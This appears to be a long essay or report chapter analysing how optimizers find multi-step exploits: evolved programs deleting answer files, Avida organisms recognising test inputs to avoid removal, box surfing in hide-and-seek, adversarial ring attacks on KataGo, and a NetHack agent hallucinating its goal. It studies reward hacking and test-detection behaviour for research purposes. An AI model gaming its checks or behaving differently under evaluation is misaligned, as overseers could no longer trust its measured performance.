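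Another case from 1997 comes from a university class in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student had evolved a neural network with an exponential output function, so that it could name squares at a wide range of distances. The evolved network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited. The exploit needed only one move, and by using an exponential output the student had unknowingly given the network a prior that favoured such moves.

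GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced a similar result. In one experiment, it scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. Evolution only had to produce one program that deleted the files. It didn't have to discover that missing files would count as success, and even programs that had played no part in the deletion received perfect scores.

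A better candidate for a depth of two comes from Avida, the platform on which Lenski and colleagues evolved the logic function EQU. Charles Ofria, a co-author of that study, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. The system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs Ofria always used in the test and to stop reproducing when they received them.

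Stopping during the test brings no advantage by itself, and reproducing faster without stopping leads to removal. If these traits came from separate mutations, evolution passed through an unrewarded step. But one mutation might have produced both, and Lehman and colleagues don't describe the ancestry. When Ofria made the test inputs random, the organisms evolved a simpler way to pass. They only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, which gave them a chance of reproducing slowly during the test and quickly afterwards.

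### The circuit that became a radio

The evolved radio seems to require far more insight than any of these. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell described an attempt to evolve a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell's evolutionary algorithm could use only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer set the switches for each design and measured the real circuit.

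Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and evolution had nothing to work with. He therefore added a reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

*a* + *k* · (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) · (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|),

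where *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. At or below 60 hertz, the circuit earned only *a*.

Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement. Layzell had set the 60-hertz limit to stop circuits from scoring with the 50-hertz hum of the mains supply, but he had not anticipated the radio signals.

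Explaining the radio took knowledge of aerials and electrical resistance and a good deal of testing, but the search could find it without either because each stage could raise the score. A circuit scored a little for amplifying any noise and more for amplifying it further. An amplifier that then happened to pick up a steady signal also scored for frequency. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that "one sudden key mutation" had let the circuit receive radio. If so, the last step had a depth of one. The reward that Layzell added to make an oscillator reachable also made the radio reachable.

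Planning might even have been a handicap here. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of one of the successful oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit. Other circuits depended on an oscilloscope that happened to be connected, or stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can include only the influences its designer thought to put in. Evolution found the radio because it physically tested each design in a room where the neighbouring computers' radio signals were present. A planner searching a model of the circuit without those signals could never have found it, however far ahead it looked.

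## Multi-step exploits learned against an opponent in hide-and-seek and Go

When a learner trains against an opponent that is also improving, what earns reward can change during training, unlike in Q\*bert, where the rules stay fixed. A trick that gained nothing may start to earn reward once the opponent has blocked an easier one. By training against opponents in two experiments, one with a simulated game of hide-and-seek and one with Go, agents that started out acting at random learned exploits with many steps that random play would almost never produce.

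### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. The play area contained three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

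The two teams trained against each other using PPO, the policy-gradient method that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. The table shows what they learned and roughly how many games they had played when they learned it.

| Stage | New strategy | Games so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
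| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before building | Not stated |

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", exploits a flaw in the simulator. An agent's move action pushes it along even when it is not standing on the ground, so an agent that grabs the box under its feet and then moves takes the box with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported", and Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted shelters but not surfing. The agents also found other flaws, and some hiders ran out of the play area, using boxes as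 shields.

Each trick became useful only because of the one before it. While the hiders stood in the open, a seeker could walk up to them, and dragging a ramp would have wasted time. Once the hiders had shelters, the seekers could use a ramp to get in. Surfing takes more steps than dragging a ramp to the wall, so the seekers had little reason to do it until the hiders locked the ramps far away. By then, the seekers had already learned from the earlier tricks how to find a ramp and climb it.

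Even so, surfing required several unrewarded steps in a row. A seeker had to drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it, ride it to the shelter and jump in. As long as the shelter hid everyone inside, the seekers were rewarded only at the end of this sequence. Surfing appeared about 270 million games after the ramp defence, more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages combined. The weak form would predict a long wait for such a strategy. But some of the delay may have come from hiders often failing to lock both ramps, which would have left the seekers an easier way in.

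If the seekers gained nothing before the final jump, surfing is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. But Baker and colleagues don't report how often seekers had already been doing parts of the sequence, or whether lucky starting positions shortened it. Objects started in random places, so some games may have begun with a box next to a ramp and a shelter close by.

### What the hide-and-seek agents needed

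The hide-and-seek agents chose their actions directly from their neural networks, without planning. A learner can therefore find a multi-step exploit without explicit search, although training had covered about 91 billion time steps by the time the seekers learned to surf.

The agents' progress also depended on how they were trained. They got as far as the ramp defence when each update used 32,000 or more short stretches of play, but with 16,000 or fewer, training never converged. During training, a second network estimated future reward using information about the whole game, including what was hidden from the agents behind walls. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agents could see, the same amount of computing never got the agents past the stage of using ramps.

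The experiments with less randomness are harder to interpret. With randomly placed walls, the agents reached all six stages even when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes. Without walls, they reached four stages in teams of one to three, and only two when each team had a single agent. This might be because varied layouts provide easy cases to learn from, or because a shelter is much harder to build without a wall to build against.

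The most useful test of the opponents' role would be to train new seekers from scratch against hiders that already lock the ramps. Baker and colleagues report no such run, so we don't know whether seekers could have learned to surf without the earlier stages.

They tried replacing competition with curiosity, rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the record of past situations included only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes a lot. When it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved them much less. As with novelty search, the result depended on what counted as new. With competition, nobody had to choose this by hand, because the opponents determined which arrangements of boxes were useful. But the comparison measured only how far agents and boxes moved, so it doesn't show whether curious agents would eventually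 have learned to surf.

One variation on the game comes closer to the kind of comparison the weak form requires. Hiders earned extra reward for eating food, but only while they were out of sight. Each time a hider ate a piece, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a shelter around the whole square to get the most food. They learned to build this shelter after about 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders built a small shelter and ignored the food.

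The hiders went from learning quickly in the easiest version to not learning at all in the hardest, although the square was only 2.25 times larger in area. We would expect this if the hiders had to get more of the work right before receiving the extra reward. But a larger shelter is also harder to build in the time available, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

In another variation, hiders had to protect food from seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and trap them there with boxes. This took about 70 billion samples when hiders were penalized for being near the outer wall after the preparation phase. It took half as many with no penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout. In that last case, the hiders learned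 to push the seekers with a long box, which let them stay near the centre.

### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search then explores likely continuations. The more positions it visits before each move, the better it plays, and it is probably stronger than any human at a few hundred visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

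Their first agent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and under the rules KataGo was using, a few enemy stones left in an area could stop it from scoring there. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but one move later it lost by about 86.

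This exploit was shallow, even though the games were long. The agent first trained against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development. Without search, that version lost every game even to a program that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win. The agent therefore had wins to learn from almost immediately, and its training took only 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

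Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while the result was still open. The first agent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new agent against the patched program, starting again from random weights, and it found a much more elaborate exploit.

The new agent first places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group, connecting its own stones into a ring. The agent slowly surrounds the ring from outside, then captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent started the inner group on move 20, began surrounding KataGo's stones on move 74 and closed the trap on move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before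 the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that information may travel around the ring inside the neural network without the network detecting that it has come back to where it started. KataGo would then count the same empty points several times and wrongly judge the ring to be safe. Normal games rarely contain such rings, so training against itself would have done little to correct the mistake.

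The table shows how often the agent won when examining 600 positions per move. "Patched" refers to the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

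At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The agent trained against KataGo was generally weak at Go. A public server ranked it at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games, and a novice on the research team beat it.

### How the Go agent learned the trap

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, the Go agent searched a tree of possible continuations before each move. On its own turns in the tree, it favoured promising moves, and on KataGo's turns, it sampled moves from KataGo's network. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they didn't use its internal weights. The agent's network then learned to imitate the moves the search preferred and to predict who would win.

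An agent with random weights would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early, weak version without search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the agent won more than half of its games. After 11 versions, they increased the last one's search from 2 to 131,072 visits per move and raised the required win rate to 75 percent. The schedule had 28 opponents. The agent also learned from its losses, because its training included other predictions, such as which player would own each point at the end.

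Training the agent took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The agent trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Much of the computing power went to running KataGo with so much search near the end of training. A version of the agent trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computing power already won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

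A Go expert on the team studied games from different points in training and found that the ring exploit developed from simpler ones. Early on, the agent beat the weakest version of KataGo but showed no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring stronger versions into building a large group that was running out of empty points. Often this group was not a ring, and KataGo could usually still escape until the move before the capture. This tactic worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps on, the agent mostly captured rings. It began to beat opponents with search regularly only near 500 million steps, as it learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance.

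The traps were longer when KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues compared games that an earlier version of the agent won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with games that the finished agent won at ten million. On average, KataGo's last chance to escape came 6.4 moves before the capture at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before at ten million.

The early moves of the trap probably came largely from what the agent's network had learned about which positions tend to lead to a win, rather than from explicit search. The agent played best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't help and may have hurt. The trap can take more than a hundred moves to set up, which is too far ahead for a search of 600 positions to cover in any detail.

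Search made more difference near the end of the trap, where a single mistake could let KataGo escape. The agent normally assumed that KataGo would choose moves without searching. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the agent had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo at a million visits, and had the agent simulate KataGo's search. The agent then found a correct move in all five, sometimes after simulating only ten visits.

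These tests changed how the finished agent searched during play. Wang and colleagues don't report training an agent without search or without the schedule of opponents. They used the schedule to overcome the difficulty of starting from random weights, which is a good reason to think it mattered, but they didn't measure how much.

The starting weights also affected what the agent found. In one run, Wang and colleagues started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and the agent learned to create a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses stones. KataGo should have passed, but the patch prevented it from doing so. The agent consistently lost to the unpatched program. The fix for the first exploit had made another one possible, much as the hiders' ramp defence left the ramps locked where seekers could climb them.

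### People can repeat the attack

The ring exploit took a lot of computation to find but is fairly easy to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the agent's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

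The agent itself adapted less well to other programs. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against, whereas Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. A person who understands the idea can adjust when an opponent replies unexpectedly, but the agent was still predicting KataGo's replies when it played the other programs.

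KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it to study the game, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before. The first few moves look bad to a person who doesn't know the plan, which is to build an inner group, let KataGo surround it, and then surround and capture KataGo's stones.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on hand-picked positions from the ring attack, using them to start about 0.08 percent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacking agent won only 5.9 percent of its games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 against the same network with search.

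Wang and colleagues then trained the agent further against the new networks, with about half the computing power of its original training. It won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a somewhat different way. The defence made the exploit require much more computing power. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a win rate above 90 percent at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 processor-days, compared with about 1,200 for a 94 percent win rate before the defence.

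Attacks continued to work against later versions of KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another ring attack that won 65 percent of games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, a further attack won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Both attacks came from training an earlier agent further, so they show how much training it takes to adapt a known exploit, not to find one from scratch.

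More search helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and went back to the last position from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

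*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation to look for weaknesses in game-playing agents. It trains no opponent and uses no gradients. It searches directly for settings in which an agent fails and keeps a varied collection of them. Finding such a setting can be much easier than reaching it through play. For instance, Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black has a simple winning strategy, but KataGo lost as Black 40 percent of the time when it played both sides. In a real game, the attacker also has to get a strong opponent into such a position, which takes most of the steps in the ring attack.

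### Whether the learners did this alone

A defender of the strong form could object that neither case shows a local optimizer working alone. The seekers learned to surf only after the hiders had blocked every easier way in. The Go agent had a planner, a copy of its victim's network and a series of 28 increasingly strong opponents. Without this help, the objection goes, the seekers would not have learned to surf and the Go agent would not have learned to beat its victim.

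For Go, the objection is largely right. Search was part of every training run, so we can't infer from the result what gradient learning would have found without it. In hide-and-seek, however, the seekers had no planner, their opponents were learning by the same local method, and nobody chose the order of the stages. If the objection is that the opponents supplied intermediate reward, it is consistent with the weak form. We have good evidence of that help besides the final success, because we can see what each side gained at every stage.

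Nobody designed this help with the exploits in mind, either. OpenAI's researchers set up the hide-and-seek game but didn't expect surfing. Wang and colleagues chose the order of opponents but didn't know about KataGo's weakness with rings until their agent had learned to use it. Self-play and starting with easier opponents are both ordinary training methods, and either can lead an agent to an exploit step by step without anyone intending it.

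Fixing exploits one at a time can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, they removed the easiest way to beat it, and the next agent they trained learned a longer one. A developer who blocks each exploit and keeps training against the repaired system does much the same thing as the hiders did when they locked the ramps.

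## A NetHack agent that reached its goal by hallucinating it

In hide-and-seek, opponents that kept improving made a long exploit reachable by rewarding the tricks that led up to it. In the dungeon game NetHack, a language model's preferences about play had a similar effect. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels below the start. The agent almost never left the first level. Instead, it learned to eat a fungus that made it hallucinate, then stayed near a monster until that monster looked like the Oracle.

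NetHack dates from 1987 and generates a new dungeon for every game, with hundreds of kinds of monster. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from, so researchers often reward the game score instead. The score has a shallow exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, because every kill earned points.

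In the Oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. According to Klissarov and colleagues, nobody had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. They report a success rate of about 30 percent for their agent, while Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent.

### Six steps to a false Oracle

The agent had to do the following:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mould appeared.
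2. Kill the mould.
3. Eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
4. Find another monster before the hallucination wore off.
5. Stay near that monster without attacking it, even if it attacked.
6. Survive until the monster looked like the Oracle.

To a hallucinating character, every monster looks like a different random creature each turn. The test for success was whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so a hallucinated Oracle counted.

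The fifth step matters because each turn near a living monster is another chance to see the Oracle. If there were 400 equally likely appearances, a monster that survived for ten turns would look like the Oracle at least once about 2.5 percent of the time, and one that survived for 100 turns about 22 percent of the time. An agent that killed every monster it met would usually do so before the monster looked like the Oracle.

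If we count only the reward for finding the Oracle, the exploit has a depth of six, and the first step alone can take thousands of moves. But the agent was also earning a second reward.

### Turning a language model's preferences into a reward

Klissarov and colleagues built the second reward from the short text messages that NetHack shows on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "The door opens." They collected about ten million screens from agents trained to maximize the game score. They then showed 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message in each pair, if either, suggested better play. Their prompt gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of good play. It didn't mention the Oracle or hallucination.

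Next, they trained a small neural network to give each message a number *r*, with higher numbers for the messages Llama 2 preferred. The network's predicted probability that Llama 2 would prefer message *a* to message *b* was

*P*(*a* over *b*) = *e*<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(*b*)</sup>).

Finally, they trained a new agent with PPO, the policy-gradient method from the earlier experiments. Besides the reward for finding the Oracle, the agent earned

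*r*(message) / *N*³

for each message, where *N* is the number of times that message had appeared in the current game. Messages in the lower half of the ranking earned nothing. A message was worth only an eighth as much the second time and a twenty-seventh as much the third time, so the agent did better by making new things happen than by repeating itself.

With the weights that Klissarov and colleagues used, finding the Oracle earned 500, while a message that scored two standard deviations above average earned only 0.2 the first time. But until the agent first triggered the success check, these message rewards were all it had to learn from.

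The agent began with no knowledge of NetHack and had to learn how to fight, move and survive through reinforcement learning. Llama 2's general knowledge of the game reached it only through the message rewards, which gave it intermediate goals. The researchers also tried having a language model choose the moves directly, but it made no progress, although they think more work on the prompts might have helped.

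### Which steps the learned reward favoured

Klissarov and colleagues published a list of the messages that received the most reward. The list suggests that the second reward encouraged the first half of the exploit and may have discouraged part of the second half.

| Step | Effect of the message reward |
|---|---|
| Survive until a mould appears | Probably helped: in another task, agents trained on this reward alone lived longer |
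| Kill the mould | Helped: several messages about kills ranked near the top |
| Eat the corpse | Helped: two messages offering a corpse to eat ranked near the top |
| Find another monster | Probably helped: messages about fighting ranked highly |
| Don't attack it | Probably hindered: hitting monsters earned reward |
| Survive until it looks like the Oracle | Unclear |

The messages about corpses are prompts that NetHack displays when a player chooses to eat while standing on a corpse, to confirm that the player wants to eat it. The agent therefore earned its reward one keystroke before it started eating. The published examples involve a sewer rat and a rothe, a kind of monster, but the network read messages letter by letter and would probably have given a similar score to a message about a mould. Because repeated messages lost value, the agent also had a reason to try corpses it hadn't eaten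 yet.

An agent with these habits would eventually eat a yellow mould without planning to hallucinate. It would then have to meet a monster, leave it alone and stay alive long enough. Some of this could happen by luck, since monsters often approach the player. The message reward therefore left perhaps two or three of the exploit's six steps unrewarded.

This is modest evidence against the strong form of the claim. PPO does no planning, yet it learned not to attack at a point where attacking probably earned a little and holding back earned nothing until the false Oracle appeared. The case fits the weak form better, because the agent's success is not the only evidence that it had help. The researchers trained the message reward before the agent started on the task, and anyone can inspect it to see which events it favoured.

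### Why other agents had not found it

Klissarov and colleagues compared their agent with one trained only on the task reward and three that earned extra reward for unfamiliar situations. None of these four made meaningful progress. A fifth agent, which received the same reward for every message regardless of content, also failed. This comparison is the most useful because the fifth agent was still rewarded for messages, but without Llama 2's preferences. Its failure shows that the preferences mattered, though not which ones.

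Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspect the language model's preferences produced a more powerful search, one that explored further and came across rarer parts of the game. Another possibility is that earlier agents died too soon. Waiting thousands of turns for a mould takes some skill at fighting, which the agent also learned from the message reward. Retraining the agent without the reward for corpse messages would help separate these explanations. If it still found the exploit about as often, survival probably mattered more than that reward.

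A change to the game may also have contributed, by making eating easier to learn than it was for agents in earlier studies. The standard version prevents agents from eating most of what they carry, so Klissarov and colleagues added an action that eats a carried item at random. This change would not explain why the comparison agents failed if they played the same modified version.

Agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with preferences from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The more knowledgeable model helped agents satisfy a faulty check, although we might expect such a model to keep them closer to the intended solution.

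Small changes in the prompt's wording also mattered. When the researchers rewrote it without changing its basic meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to find the real Oracle. In another test, they kept the original prompt but changed the check so that hallucinating agents no longer passed. The agent could still complete the task, though less often.

The same learning algorithm could therefore reach either the exploit or the honest solution, depending on slight differences in rewards unrelated to the Oracle. If the researchers had written the second prompt first, they might have seen an agent behaving as intended and concluded that the success check was sound.

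Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards can each produce acceptable behaviour when an agent optimizes them separately, but produce unwanted behaviour when it optimizes their sum. They have some reason to regard the message reward as close to human intuition, because in a task that used the game score, an agent trained on the score alone killed its pet in 99 percent of games, while an agent trained on the message reward alone did so in 33 percent.

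But the reward for finding the Oracle was unsafe even by itself, because its success check accepted hallucinations. An agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it never got far enough to benefit from this flaw. Adding the message reward gave the agent the skills to reach it. The researchers suggest that the same effect may appear in other systems, such as chat agents, but they didn't test this.

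### Exploring without knowledge of the game

Rewarding an agent for whatever is new, the obvious alternative to a language model's advice, can go wrong quickly. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that a developer named Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left the first room, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

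The Go-Explore algorithm takes a more systematic approach. In the version that *First return, then explore* tested most widely on Atari games, it repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored situation, favouring those it has visited less.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
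4. Store any new situations, along with the actions that led to them.

To avoid storing millions of nearly identical screens, the algorithm shrinks each one to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one "cell". When it finds a better route to a cell, it replaces the old route. After this search, a second stage trains a neural network to repeat the best routes reliably.

The researchers designed Go-Explore to solve two problems that they believe hold back agents rewarded for novelty. Such an agent can forget how to reach a promising area once the area is no longer new. It may also fail to return because it keeps taking exploratory actions on the way. Loading a saved game to return to the area avoids both problems.

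An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much returning to earlier states can help. The robot received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and PPO with an added reward for rarely visited cells found none in two billion. Go-Explore found ways to fill every shelf within 20 million frames. It used the same definition of a cell as the second version of PPO, so the difference came from how each method used that information.

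In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long stretches between rewards, the previous best average score was 11,618. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 when it used coarse images to define cells, and 1.7 million when it used the character's room, position, level and keys. The human record is 1.2 million. Go-Explore doesn't need a language model, but it does much better with help from a person who knows which features matter.

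The researchers also dealt with two bugs in the software that runs the Atari games. One kept scores in Montezuma's Revenge from exceeding a million, and they patched it so they could compare their agents with the human record. The other led them to end each game at the first death when they tested a version of Go-Explore that returns to stored situations by playing instead of by loading a save.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't use hand-designed cells. It runs several copies of the game in parallel, each taking a short series of random actions. Copies that fail restart from the surviving copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. If every copy fails, they all restart from earlier saved states.

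Mhammedi and Cohan judge how familiar a situation is by training one network to predict the output of another, fixed network. The first network's predictions are worse in situations it has rarely seen. One of the unsuccessful comparison agents in NetHack used the same measure as a reward for training its policy, whereas Mhammedi and Cohan use it only to decide where to continue searching. They report finding high-scoring routes on difficult exploration tasks with about a tenth as much play as standard methods that reward novelty.

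The definition of failure affects which exploits this method can find. Mhammedi and Cohan allow the search to treat a single lost life as a failure, which makes it more efficient. But a search with that rule would discard any route that involves losing a life on purpose, as Go-Explore does to get past hazards.

A search like this might have found the false Oracle without a language model. Saved games would help a lot, because the search could return to a state in which the character was hallucinating and try the remaining steps hundreds of times without waiting for another mould. But it would have to recognise that state as worth keeping. If cells recorded only the character's position, hallucinating in a familiar room would not count as new. If they recorded every detail of the screen, the constantly changing monsters would produce endless new cells, much like the flowers in Pokémon. A cell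 that included the word NetHack displays when a character is hallucinating would work well, but someone would have to know to record that word.

### Minecraft items that were never crafted

The NetHack agent received its prior knowledge as a reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project in which a Minecraft agent had prior knowledge built into its policy but still used a very shallow exploit.

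Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. People need around ten minutes of continuous play to get a diamond, and that involves far too many correct actions for an untrained agent to find by chance. The OpenAI researchers therefore first trained their agent to imitate people. They recorded a small amount of play along with the players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a model to infer those actions from the video. They used this model to label a huge collection of online Minecraft videos, and their agent learned to copy the labelled play. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items.

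The agent found that it could click an item in the game's recipe book and close the inventory before the materials had moved into place. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had not crafted it or used any materials. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it.

This exploit takes about two actions and gives its reward immediately. Imitating people may have made it easier to find, since human players open the recipe book and click on items more often than an untrained agent pressing keys at random would.

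The exploit also stopped the agent from learning anything more advanced. A player needs a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, but the agent had learned to collect its reward with a fake one. The researchers think this is the main reason the agent never learned even the preparatory steps for making a pickaxe. The reward was deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense, and it would have kept the agent from finding any exploits that require better tools.

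The problem didn't occur when the researchers started from a model specialized in the first few minutes of human play, when people nearly always make crafting tables and simple tools. They suggest this model was already so likely to craft properly that it began earning rewards for later items, which a fake table could never provide. If so, how much human play an agent has copied matters less than whether it can already reach rewards beyond the exploit.

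## How people found ways to run their own code inside Mario games

The NetHack agent's exploit took six steps, and a second reward encouraged about half of them. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have found exploits in Mario games that are at least as deep, though the games offer almost no reward for the early steps. These exploits let players run their own code inside the game, which is called arbitrary code execution. Masterjun's 2014 run of Super Mario World is an example. Unlike the Atari, hide-and-seek and NetHack agents, the people who found these exploits could read the game's program and inspect its memory while it ran.

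### How positions and button presses become instructions

A console keeps both its program and its data in memory as numbers. The processor reads the number at one address, carries out the instruction it stands for, and moves on to the next. Nothing marks a number as an instruction or as data, so if a bug sends the processor to the wrong address, it will run whatever numbers are there as instructions.

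On the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), for example, the number 96 is the instruction to leave the current routine and return to the code that called it. It can also be Mario's coin count. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method in which the player collects exactly 96 coins to put a return instruction where the processor will need one.

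The NES also stores button presses as a number. Each of the controller's eight buttons sets one binary digit of a byte, which can hold any value from 0 to 255. By choosing which buttons to hold, a player can in principle enter any one-byte instruction, and can change it 60 times a second. According to -7 in *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, the hard part is finding a bug that takes the processor out of the game's own program. Even bugs that visibly wreck a game often don't do this.

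Players may also have to build up control in stages. In *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe a seven-stage exploit of Pokémon Red. They reset the console while it was saving, which left them with 255 Pokémon. Rearranging these overwrote other memory, including the item list. Each kind of item has a number that the console can also run as an instruction, and throwing items away lowers the count stored next to that number. By swapping and discarding items, they wrote a 14-byte program that only read the controller and stored the result. They then used button presses to write a better program for reading button presses, and so on. None of these steps earned anything in the game, and some items crashed it just by appearing in the menu.

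Most of the exploits in this section come from tool-assisted speedruns. The player creates the run in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, by advancing the game one frame at a time and reloading a saved state after a mistake. The result is a list of button presses that a device can replay on a real console.

### The enemy that Yoshi should not be able to eat

*SNES Super Mario World "game end glitch" in 00:41.68* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) reaches the credits of Super Mario World in under 42 seconds. The run depends on a trick Masterjun discovered with Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides. Yoshi can eat many enemies, but not the Charging Chuck.

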